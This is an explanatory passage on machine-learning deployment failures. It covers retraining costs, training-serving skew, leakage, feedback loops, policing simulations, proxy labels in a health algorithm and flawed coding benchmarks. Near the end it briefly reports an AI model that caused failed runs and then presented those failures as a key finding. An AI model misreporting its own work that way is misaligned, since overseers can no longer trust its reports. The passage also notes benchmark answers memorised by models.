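Here $L_t$ is the most recently trained model's average loss in period $t$, and $\theta_t$ is 1 if the team retrains then and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose retraining costs $2,000, each wrong prediction costs $5, and the system scores 10,000 tickets a week. Then $\alpha=0.04$. Retraining breaks even if it lowers the error rate by four percentage points for one week, or by one point for four weeks. A company with a tenth of the traffic would need ten times the improvement to break even.

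The team has to make this decision before it knows how much retraining will help, and often before it knows whether anything has changed. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining when

$$P(\text{shift})>\frac{\text{churn cost}}{\text{bias cost}}.$$

Churn cost is the cost of an unnecessary retraining, including computing, deployment risk and the chance that the new model is worse. Bias cost is the accumulated error from keeping an outdated model. If churn cost is $2,000 and bias cost is $10,000, the team should retrain once it thinks a shift is more than 20% likely. This assumes that retraining costs the same whether or not there was a shift, and that it removes all the bias. If retraining removes only half, the threshold rises to 40%. The paper suggests assuming a higher chance of a shift around events such as product launches and price changes, and requiring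 stronger evidence in quiet periods.

Automatic retraining has drawbacks that are hard to put into dollars. Vela and colleagues warn that it can make a model lose what it learned earlier, and that the result may depend on the random numbers used to start the training. It also needs a steady supply of new labels, which people may take a long time to produce and which the model's own past decisions may have influenced. For reasons like these, many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred not to retrain models automatically.

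## When the system creates the mismatch itself

A company's own software can create a data mismatch even if its customers and their problems stay the same. In training-serving skew, the code that feeds the live model collects or computes inputs differently from the code that prepared the training data. In a feedback loop, the model's decisions alter the records used for its next training run. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, uses "training-serving skew" more broadly to mean any difference between performance in training and in serving, and includes feedback loops among its causes.

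### One feature, two paths

One feature of a support ticket is how long the customer has waited for a first reply. Say a clinic files a ticket at 2 p.m. on Monday, and the system scores it at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, when nobody has replied yet. The correct value is 20 hours.

For training, a nightly job reads old tickets from the company's data warehouse. It measures the time from filing until a person first replied, or until the escalation if nobody had, and records it in hours. For serving, a different program, which another team wrote in another language, gets the same fact from the ticketing software. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model uses only this feature. With $h$ as the hours waited, its score is

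$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-0.2h}},$$

and tickets above 0.5 go to a senior engineer. Several ordinary faults in the serving program would change the clinic's score:

| Fault in the serving program | Value of $h$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.73 |
| It counts the automatic acknowledgement e-mail as a reply | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| It finds no reply time and fills in zero | 0 | 0.05 |
| It reads a table that the company last refreshed at midnight | 10 | 0.27 |
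| It passes minutes instead of hours | 1,200 | 1.00 |

The company would soon notice the mistake with minutes, because every ticket older than 15 minutes would go to a senior engineer. The other faults give no obvious sign. The clinic, for example, gets a low but plausible score and keeps waiting.

Using the same calculation in both programs often matters more than using the right one. If both used minutes, the learned weight would be one-sixtieth as large and the scores would be the same. If both filled blanks with zero, the model would lose some information, but it could still learn that tickets with a zero often escalate.

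One product team, which used a model to improve how it collected in-app feedback, had a very simple case of skew. Separate code generated the training and serving data, and a text feature was in camel case (with capitals inside the words) in training but in lower case in serving. The model therefore received values in serving that had never occurred in training. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model's quality measurably improved.

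A language model can have the same problem if the serving code formats conversations differently from the training data. The misrouted requests that Anthropic reported in 2025 are a related case because that fault also occurred between the customer and the model.

### Leakage

Training data can also include information that won't be available when the model makes its prediction, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the data warehouse records which team closed each ticket, and the entry is "senior engineering" for 95% of escalated tickets and for no others. Offline, a model that relies on this field catches 95% of escalations with no false alarms. While a ticket is open, the field still reads "support desk", so the live model catches none. The data-checking guide for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists labels treated as features among common data problems.

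Leakage is often harder to spot than this. The number of messages on a ticket looks like a harmless feature, but a count taken when the ticket closes includes the messages sent after the escalation. The IBM researchers avoided this by recording each feature just before the escalation.

Ordinary offline tests can't reveal leakage because the tickets held back for testing come from the same warehouse and contain the same field. Testing on data from after the training period, as Google recommends, is good general practice but doesn't solve this problem, because the next day's completed records contain the field too. Comparing the next-day score with the live score can reveal the leak. The same example should get exactly the same result offline and live, so Google regards a discrepancy as a probable engineering error. If a model scored 0.90 on held-back tickets, 0.88 on the next day's stored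 tickets and 0.60 on live ones, the team should look for the cause of the 0.28 drop in its own code before attributing it to customers.

### Logs, shared code and schemas

The most thorough defence is to train on the feature values the model received in serving, instead of computing them separately. When the system scores a ticket, it saves those exact values, and when the label arrives, the company joins it to them by ticket number. This also prevents most leakage, since the log can't contain a fact that the system didn't have yet. YouTube's home page switched to this method, and Google reports significantly better quality and simpler code. Teams that can't log everything can log a small fraction and use it to check that the training and serving values match.

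Logging has drawbacks. A new feature has no history in the log, so the team must wait for one to build up or reconstruct it, which brings back the second path. Fixing a bug in the serving program can also make predictions worse until the team retrains the model. If the company corrects the program so that blanks no longer become zeros, the old log still contains the zeros, and the model trained on it receives values it hasn't learned to handle.

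Sharing code between training and serving is a weaker defence, but it helps with features that weren't logged. Training processes records in bulk while serving handles one request at a time, so the lookups usually have to differ. Google suggests converting the lookup results to a common format and running the same code on them in both places, preferably in one programming language. Shared code can't help if the table behind a lookup changes between serving and training. Saving hourly or daily copies of a slowly changing table reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

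Teams can also check the data against a schema, a written list of what each feature should look like. For the waiting time, the schema might require one number on every ticket, between 0 and 720. This would catch the 1,200 in the table above but none of the other wrong values, which all satisfy the schema. Those can be caught by adding a limit on how far the distribution in serving may differ from the one in training. If 2% of training tickets have a wait near zero and 60% of live ones do, the check should raise an alarm. A separate limit can be set on how far each batch of data may differ from the one before. When another product team moved to a new machine-learning platform, a schema check found that features were missing from a large part of the team's training data, and the team traced the problem to a bug in the code that generated those features.

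Writing a schema for hundreds of features is tedious, but software can draft one. TensorFlow's tool creates a schema by examining the data, and the system described in *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* suggests constraints based on a profile of the data and thresholds based on its past quality. Setting the limits well is harder. The ticket company's training tickets are older than many of its live ones, so waiting times will differ somewhat even if every program is correct, and a strict limit would raise false alarms every day. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a method whose precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier one in a case study at a large technology company. Even with such a big improvement, most alarms could still be false if the earlier method's precision was low.

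### What teams don't tell each other

Companies end up with two versions of a feature largely because different people build the model and the product around it. At Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 20 practitioners about problems that arose because one group made a wrong assumption about another's work. They collected 140 such mismatches, which they traced to 232 pieces of information that somebody had failed to pass on:

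| Subject of the missing information | Share |
|---|---|
| The trained model | 36% |
| The environment where the model runs | 16% |
| The task and its purpose | 15% |
| Raw data | 10% |
| The environment where engineers integrate the model | 9% |
| Data in operation | 8% |
| Training data | 6% |

Some of the practitioners' stories are about skew. An operations engineer described prototypes that depended on a long, complicated data pipeline. In deployment, the data came straight from sensors, so someone had to rebuild the pipeline. A software engineer saw odd failures in models moved from R to Python and traced them to differences in how the two languages handle decimal numbers. A data scientist couldn't reproduce bad predictions because the team had no copy of the live inputs, which a log of served features would have supplied.

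The shares imply that only about a dozen of the 232 pieces concerned how either the training or the live pipeline prepares data. Missing test cases and missing model specifications were both more common. Skew could still be common, because Lewis and colleagues counted only problems that people noticed and that sharing information would have prevented. They also drew their interviewees from their own contacts. In a follow-up survey of 31 people, including 15 of the interviewees, data scientists thought the model's evaluation results were the most important thing to share, while software engineers put test cases, known limitations and the meaning of the outputs first. Most interviewees couldn't name an operations colleague on their team when asked, so it's unclear who on those teams would compare the live inputs with the training data.

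### Feedback loops

A model can change its own data even when the code is consistent. Suppose 60% of customers who report lost records demand an escalation if the ordinary support desk handles their tickets, but only 10% do if a senior engineer helps them at once. The company uses a threshold of 0.5. It trains its first model on tickets from before the system existed, then retrains every month on the latest month's tickets.

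| Month | Predicted chance of escalation | Who handles the tickets | Customers who demand an escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | Senior engineers | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1 | Support desk | 60% |
| 3 | 0.6 | Senior engineers | 10% |
| 4 | 0.1 | Support desk | 60% |

Each model fits the latest data perfectly but predicts incorrectly for the month in which it runs. This would look like concept shift to someone who checks only the labels. The usual response is to retrain sooner, but here that would only make the reversals more frequent.

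This is a direct loop, in which a model's outputs affect the data on which that same model later trains. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the outside world. Suppose another department has a model that picks customers for a courtesy call, partly by how often they have demanded escalations. The calls calm those customers, so they demand fewer escalations, and the ticket model learns that their tickets are harmless and stops flagging them. Their problems then drag on until they start demanding escalations again, and the department calls them again. Each team's records show customers whose behaviour keeps changing for no apparent reason. A hidden loop is harder to find than a direct one because neither team has both halves of the loop in its data.

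### When retraining settles down

The tickets in the table alternate for ever, but some loops settle. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a condition under which they do. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Ordinary theory assumes one fixed distribution of data. Theirs has a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for each possible model, where $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers. Retraining then means finding the model with the smallest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

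$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Here $Z$ is one example with its features and label, and $\ell$ is the loss. A model is stable if retraining on the data its deployment produces returns the same model.

The condition involves three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

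$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

"Performative Prediction" shows that each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks whenever this number is below 1. It also shows that retraining may never settle if any one of the assumptions fails.

For the tickets about lost records, let $\theta$ be the predicted chance of escalation. Suppose the company stops using a threshold and instead gives customers attention in proportion to $\theta$, and that the share who demand an escalation is then $0.6-0.5\,\theta$. Starting from a prediction of 0.6, successive retrainings give 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125, approaching 0.4, where the prediction matches the outcome. With squared error as the loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 here, so each retraining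 halves the distance to 0.4. A threshold breaks the condition because moving a prediction from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the escalation rate by 50 percentage points. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0. Many production systems act on a threshold, so convergence may be less typical than it looks, although a system with many kinds of ticket near the threshold would change more gradually.

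A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. Suppose a bank's high risk scores lead to high interest rates, which in turn cause more defaults. The numbers here are invented, but the formulas come from a coin-tossing example in *Performative Prediction*. The variable $x$ is 1 for applicants with a warning sign on their record and $-1$ for the rest. The bank predicts a default probability of $0.5+\theta x$, but the true probability is $0.5+0.2x+0.2\,\theta x$. Retraining settles at $\theta=0.25$. The bank then predicts that 75% of applicants with the sign will default, and 75% do. Its average squared error is 0.1875. At $\theta=1/3$, it would predict 83% and 77% would default, but its average squared error would be lower, at 0.1833. The larger $\theta$ raises the default rate among applicants with the sign and lowers it among the rest, which makes both groups easier to predict.

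So the model with the lowest loss does more to bring about its own predictions, and its low loss doesn't make it the best model for a bank that wants its loans repaid. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and loss-minimising models are close together when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\gamma$. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can also be far apart, and give methods for minimising the loss directly. The theory also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever the company deploys it, so it leaves out changes in the outside world and customers who remember how the company treated them last year.

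### Selective labels

A system often gets labels only for the cases it selects. A bank finds out whether borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Google gives the example of an app store that ranks apps for each search by their past clicks from that search. In tests a new version behaves almost exactly like the old one, so the team launches it. No new app then ever appears in the results, because an app with no click history isn't shown and so can't get clicks.

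A result's position on the page causes a milder form of the problem. People click the top result more often simply because it is at the top, and the model treats those clicks as evidence of quality. Google addresses this by including position as a feature in training, so that the model learns how much position affects clicks, and by giving every candidate the same position in serving.

The ticket company could treat its own decisions similarly, by training with "a senior engineer took this ticket" as a feature and setting it to "no" when scoring a new ticket. The model would then estimate what happens without a senior engineer's help, and the monthly reversals would stop. But this works only if the support desk kept some of the tickets about lost records, because otherwise the model has no examples of how those tickets turn out without that help.

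### Predictive policing

Police departments use crime records to predict where to send patrols, and patrols produce more crime records. In a 2016 simulation of drug crime in Oakland, Lum and Isaac found that PredPol, a commercial prediction system, would repeatedly send police back to the same neighbourhoods. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained the result with a model simple enough to analyse exactly.

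The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. The goal is to divide patrols between the areas in proportion to their crime.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn's long-run share of red balls is random rather than fixed at half, and its distribution depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If the rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues use rates of 10% in A and 11% in B as an example. When the urn is evenly split, the odds that a new ball is black, for B, are 11 to 10. When the odds in the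 urn reach 11 to 10, the odds for a new ball are 121 to 100. The odds for a new ball are always 1.1 times the odds in the urn, so B's share keeps growing.

With rates this close, the runaway loop is extremely slow. Leaving aside luck in the early draws, B's count grows as A's count to the power 1.1. After nearly 50 million days, the urn has a million balls for A and about four million for B, so B still gets only 80% of patrols. The loop works much faster if the rates are further apart or the system discards old records. In simulations of two Oakland neighbourhoods, with estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a probability of 1% per round. The busier neighbourhood's fair share was 56.7%, but within 1,000 days it was getting essentially every patrol.

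These results assume that all records come from patrols. The loop is much weaker if residents' reports follow the true crime rates and count equally with crimes that officers discover. The paper's formula then gives the busier Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols in the long run, compared with the 56.7% that would match its share of crime. For crime rates of 10% and 11%, B would get 53.6% instead of 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues are right that reports don't remove the error entirely, but the remaining error is small in the urn model. PredPol did worse in their simulations, and its predictions still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reported crimes.

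Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler object in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that most real systems rely mainly on crimes the public reports, such as burglary. They analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions, where officers received a map of 20 small target areas each day. An algorithm picked the areas on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst picked them on the others. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of days. Arrests were about twice as high inside the algorithm's target areas as inside the analysts', which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to higher crime rates in the algorithm's areas.

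The trial provides evidence about arrests, but it doesn't test for a loop. Each division's trial lasted less than eight months, and days using the algorithm alternated with days using the analyst, so any changes the patrols made to later records would have affected both. If the analysts were biased, an equally biased algorithm would also have shown no difference. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), by HRDAG, the research group behind the Oakland simulation, replies to critics that even representative crime data become unrepresentative once police follow the algorithm. The claim holds if the crimes officers discover go back into the data, so a system that used only residents' reports would mostly avoid the problem.

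But reports have their own bias. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá and kept only a share of the crimes in each district, based on how often victims there report them. Districts where people report less got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate. The labels were selective even without a feedback loop, since the simulation didn't send out patrols.

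The algorithm should also be compared with what police would do without it. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days in Baltimore and found that traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers where past crime was highest, creates similar feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions of the simulation, the bias was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. A loop is mathematically likely wherever patrols generate much of the data, but its strength in a real city and whom it harms depend on local records, which simulations only approximate.

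Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If police go to A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the department discards 90% of the records of crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. Each area then contributes records in proportion to its crime rather than its patrols. In their simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol close to the true rates. The correction assumes that officers on patrol find crime at the true rate in both areas. If they search people more readily in A, the correction doesn't remove that bias.

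### Randomised exploration

Engineers can't correct for selection if the system never selects some cases, so they sometimes make a few of the decisions at random. Google gives the example of a filter that blocks 75% of spam. If the team lets a random 1% of all mail through and trains on how people label it, the filter still blocks at least 74%, and the training data are no longer limited to mail that the old filter let through. Google considers this less practical for a filter that blocks 95% or more.

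This kind of random sampling does more harm when a mistake means more than an unwanted e-mail. Suppose the ticket system flags 300 tickets a day, including those of 28 customers in serious trouble. If it leaves a random 1% of flagged tickets with the support desk, it gets three useful labels a day, but about once every four days a customer in serious trouble doesn't get a senior engineer. Collecting 400 labels takes over four months. Holding back 5% would shorten that to less than four weeks without changing the total harm. At either rate, about 37 customers in serious trouble would miss out on a senior engineer, because that is how many a random 400 flagged tickets contain.

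Those labels can answer many questions at once if the system records the probability of each decision. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, built a general service for this at Microsoft. For each decision it logs the situation $x$, the action $a$, the result $r$ and the probability $p$ with which the system chose that action. The average result of any other decision rule $\pi$ is then approximately

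$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,\frac{r_t}{p_t}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the rule would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise. Suppose the system withholds help on 5% of 1,000 flagged tickets, and 30 of those 50 customers demand an escalation. Each of the 30 counts as $1/0.05=20$ customers, so the estimate is that 600 of the 1,000, or 60%, would have demanded an escalation without help. These are importance weights again, but here the company knows the probabilities because it set them. Because the estimate is based on only 50 customers, it still has a typical error of about 7 percentage points.

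The same log can evaluate rules devised after the system collected it, whereas an ordinary A/B test has to run each rule on live customers. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that evaluating a billion rules takes only as much data as 21 A/B tests. They report that the service raised clicks by 25% to 30% in content recommendation and revenue by 18% in another deployment, though the range in the paper's introduction is 14% to 25%. Those gains came from the whole system, which learned continuously from new data, so they don't show how much the randomisation contributed.

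Mistakes in the log can undo the benefit. Editors at Microsoft's news site MSN sometimes lock a story in place. A typical system would record their choice instead of the algorithm's, which makes the logged probability wrong. Training on results as they arrive is also a problem, because clickbait gets its clicks quickly and the model will favour it for a while. To avoid this, Microsoft's service waits the same length of time after every decision before it releases the result for training. A ticket company would have to do the same, since angry customers complain within hours and patient ones may take weeks.

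## When the label or test score stands in for the wrong thing

Even if the ticket company's training data matched its live data perfectly, its model could still fail customers in serious trouble, because it learns to predict which customers will demand an escalation. In the invented figures from earlier, this metric gap did more harm than either the changed data or the faulty script. Such a gap can exist from the day a team picks its label or test, before anyone tries hard to raise the score.

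### From training loss to the real goal

There are usually several ways to measure how well a model serves its purpose, and the more direct measures are slower or more expensive to obtain.

| Measure | In the ticket system | When the company knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | How far the predicted probabilities are from the labels | During training |
| Offline metric | Share of old escalations among each day's 300 highest-scoring tickets | Minutes later |
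| Online metric | Share of live customers who demand an escalation, in a randomised trial | After some weeks |
| Business result | Share of customers who renew their contracts | After up to a year |
| Real goal | Share of customers in serious trouble who reach a senior engineer in time | Only if someone reviews the tickets |

The training loss can fall without improving the offline metric. A common loss for yes-or-no labels is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. Suppose a new model lowers the predicted chance of escalation for routine tickets, which never escalate, from 0.10 to 0.02. The loss on each falls from 0.105 to 0.020, and because most tickets are routine, the average loss falls. But those tickets were never among the day's top 300, so the system still flags the same tickets.

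A model that scores better offline may not improve the online metric. For example, a new model might catch more of the past ticket escalations, but mainly ones where the support desk would have called a senior engineer anyway. A change in the mix of tickets can also prevent an offline gain from improving the online metric.

The trial could reduce the number of customers who demand an escalation without raising renewals, because those customers might have renewed anyway. A high renewal rate also doesn't prove that the company helped people in time. The clinic that lost access to its records may renew only because moving to another supplier would take months.

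Many of these failures come from a label that records the wrong thing, an average that hides poor results for one group, a metric that gives the same weight to minor and serious errors, or an offline score that doesn't predict the effect on live users.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them with unusually full access to its inputs, its predictions and the label it was built to predict. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013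 and 2015.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict a patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who were above the 55th.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

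The reason was that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, jobs and child care, as well as low trust in the health system and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. A model that accurately predicts cost reproduces the effects of all these factors.

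To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels. They then looked at the patients to whom each model gave scores in the top 3%:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
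| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group's share of total spending fell by about a quarter, which might worry a hospital that wants to save money. However, its share of avoidable costs, which such a programme can most plausibly prevent, hardly changed.

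The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile, comes from a simulation, not from a model trained on a new label. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above that percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This used patients' actual health in the year to be predicted, which no model has in advance. The figure shows how large the disparity was, but the 26.7% is a better guide to what relabelling alone might achieve.

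The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%.

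*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label. That is probably true if the check measures how well the model predicts cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with a fairly simple comparison of the score against a second measure, illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* tells reviewers to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The manufacturer could have answered yes in good faith, since sicker people do cost more on average and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. It would be more useful to ask whether people with equal needs get equal labels.

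The choice of inputs also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies it in the same case. For instance, past spending helps a model predict future spending, but it may do so partly by identifying people who have trouble getting care.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Someone has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so if Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the study would understate the disparity. The programme also aims to help patients, and the sickest people aren't necessarily those whom an extra nurse would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest benefit most. Testing that assumption would require evidence on how patients fare with and without the programme.

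### Averages and unequal errors

Suppose 95% of the ticket company's troubled customers write in English and 5% in Portuguese. The current model reaches 90% of the English writers in time and 30% of the Portuguese writers, or 87.0% overall. A new model reaches 92% and 10%, or 87.9% overall. The company launches the new model because its overall figure is higher, and the Portuguese writers' chance of timely help falls by two-thirds.

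Differences in model performance between groups are common in medicine. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models that predict deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse for poorer people. A team can check for this by scoring each group separately, if it knows which groups to examine and has enough cases in each. If the company has 40 troubled customers a day, only two write in Portuguese, so collecting 100 of their cases would take about ten working weeks. Separate scores also wouldn't have revealed the problem with the health-care algorithm, because its cost predictions were similarly accurate for both races.

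An average can also treat every error as equally bad. Suppose 40 of 1,000 tickets come from customers in serious trouble, and the company has two models to choose from:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Troubled customers flagged | 20 | 36 |
| Troubled customers missed | 20 | 4 |
| Other tickets flagged | 10 | 56 |
| Other tickets left with the support desk | 950 | 904 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 94% |
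| Cost of errors | $20,500 | $6,800 |

The last row is based on assumed costs of $1,000 for each troubled customer missed and $50 for each ordinary ticket sent to a senior engineer. Model A is more accurate, but its errors cost three times as much.

The company can choose between the models without knowing exact costs. Model A misses 16 more troubled customers and Model B raises 46 more false alarms, so Model B is better if a miss costs more than about three false alarms. IBM's analysts made a similar judgement when they accepted a model whose warnings were correct only one time in sixty.

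The costs also determine the right threshold. If a ticket has a probability $p$ of coming from a troubled customer, leaving it with the support desk has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}}+c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

With the costs above, the threshold is $50/1{,}050$, or about 0.05. The usual 0.5 is right only if the two errors cost the same. The formula assumes accurate probabilities and enough senior engineers to take every flagged ticket. If they can take only 300 a day, the company should choose the tickets with the largest expected savings. For example, a ticket with a 10% chance of a $10,000 loss would come before one with a 50% chance of a $500 loss.

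### Offline gains and business results at Booking.com

The travel site Booking.com has unusually good evidence on whether offline scores predict online effects, because it measures both. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) reported that the company used hundreds of models and had validated all of them in randomised experiments on its visitors.

*150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi et al., 2019) reviews about 150 customer-facing applications built by dozens of teams. For cases where a team had tested a new version of a model against one that already worked, it compares the relative change in the offline score with the relative change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book. Versions with larger offline gains did not, on the whole, bring larger business gains; the correlation was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27.

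That comparison covers far fewer than 150 models. The width of the interval implies about 22 pairs, so the data can't rule out a modest positive correlation, but they make a strong one unlikely. Machine Learning at Scale's *#10 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* accurately describes the two kinds of performance as not strongly correlated.

The pairs also came from models that had already succeeded, so the result concerns fairly late improvements to good models. It doesn't imply that a model that guesses at random would do just as well. Bernardi and colleagues call offline performance a health check, which seems about right. A bad score is a good reason not to launch, but a slightly better score than last month's is little help in predicting what customers will do.

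They suggest several reasons for the disagreement. The first model may already have gained most of the available value. The old and new versions may agree about nearly every customer. For example, if two ticket models differ on 2% of tickets and the new one is right about three-quarters of those, the share of tickets treated correctly rises by only one percentage point, and a trial may be too small to detect the benefit. Some customers may find very accurate predictions unsettling. A model may also increase clicks without increasing bookings, for example by showing so many similar hotels that visitors keep comparing them.

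An offline score usually leaves out speed as well. In a separate experiment, Booking.com slowed its pages and found that about 30% more delay lowered its conversion rate, the share of visitors who book, by roughly 0.5%. A larger model that predicts better could therefore still lose the company money if it slows the pages.

### Benchmarks for language models

A company that builds on a language model often chooses it by its scores on public benchmarks, which are offline tests built from other people's tasks. One of the most widely used was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a bug description and the project's code, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it hasn't seen. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three reviewers per problem, and removed the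 faulty ones.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

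There are about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of problem descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out. It had apparently learned about the parameter from the project's release notes.

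Flawed tests lower a score and memorised answers raise it, so a score can look reasonable even when both problems are present. The independent research group Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for *SWE-bench Verified*, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced verdicts in *The Epoch Brief* on four more benchmarks, three of which Epoch had graded as flawed.

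Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to how well a model does a particular job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. In this first round, with six models and 11 tasks, the two best models met 65% of those expectations on average, but all of their work would have needed revision or been unacceptable from a human. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

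*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but on Epoch's own work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

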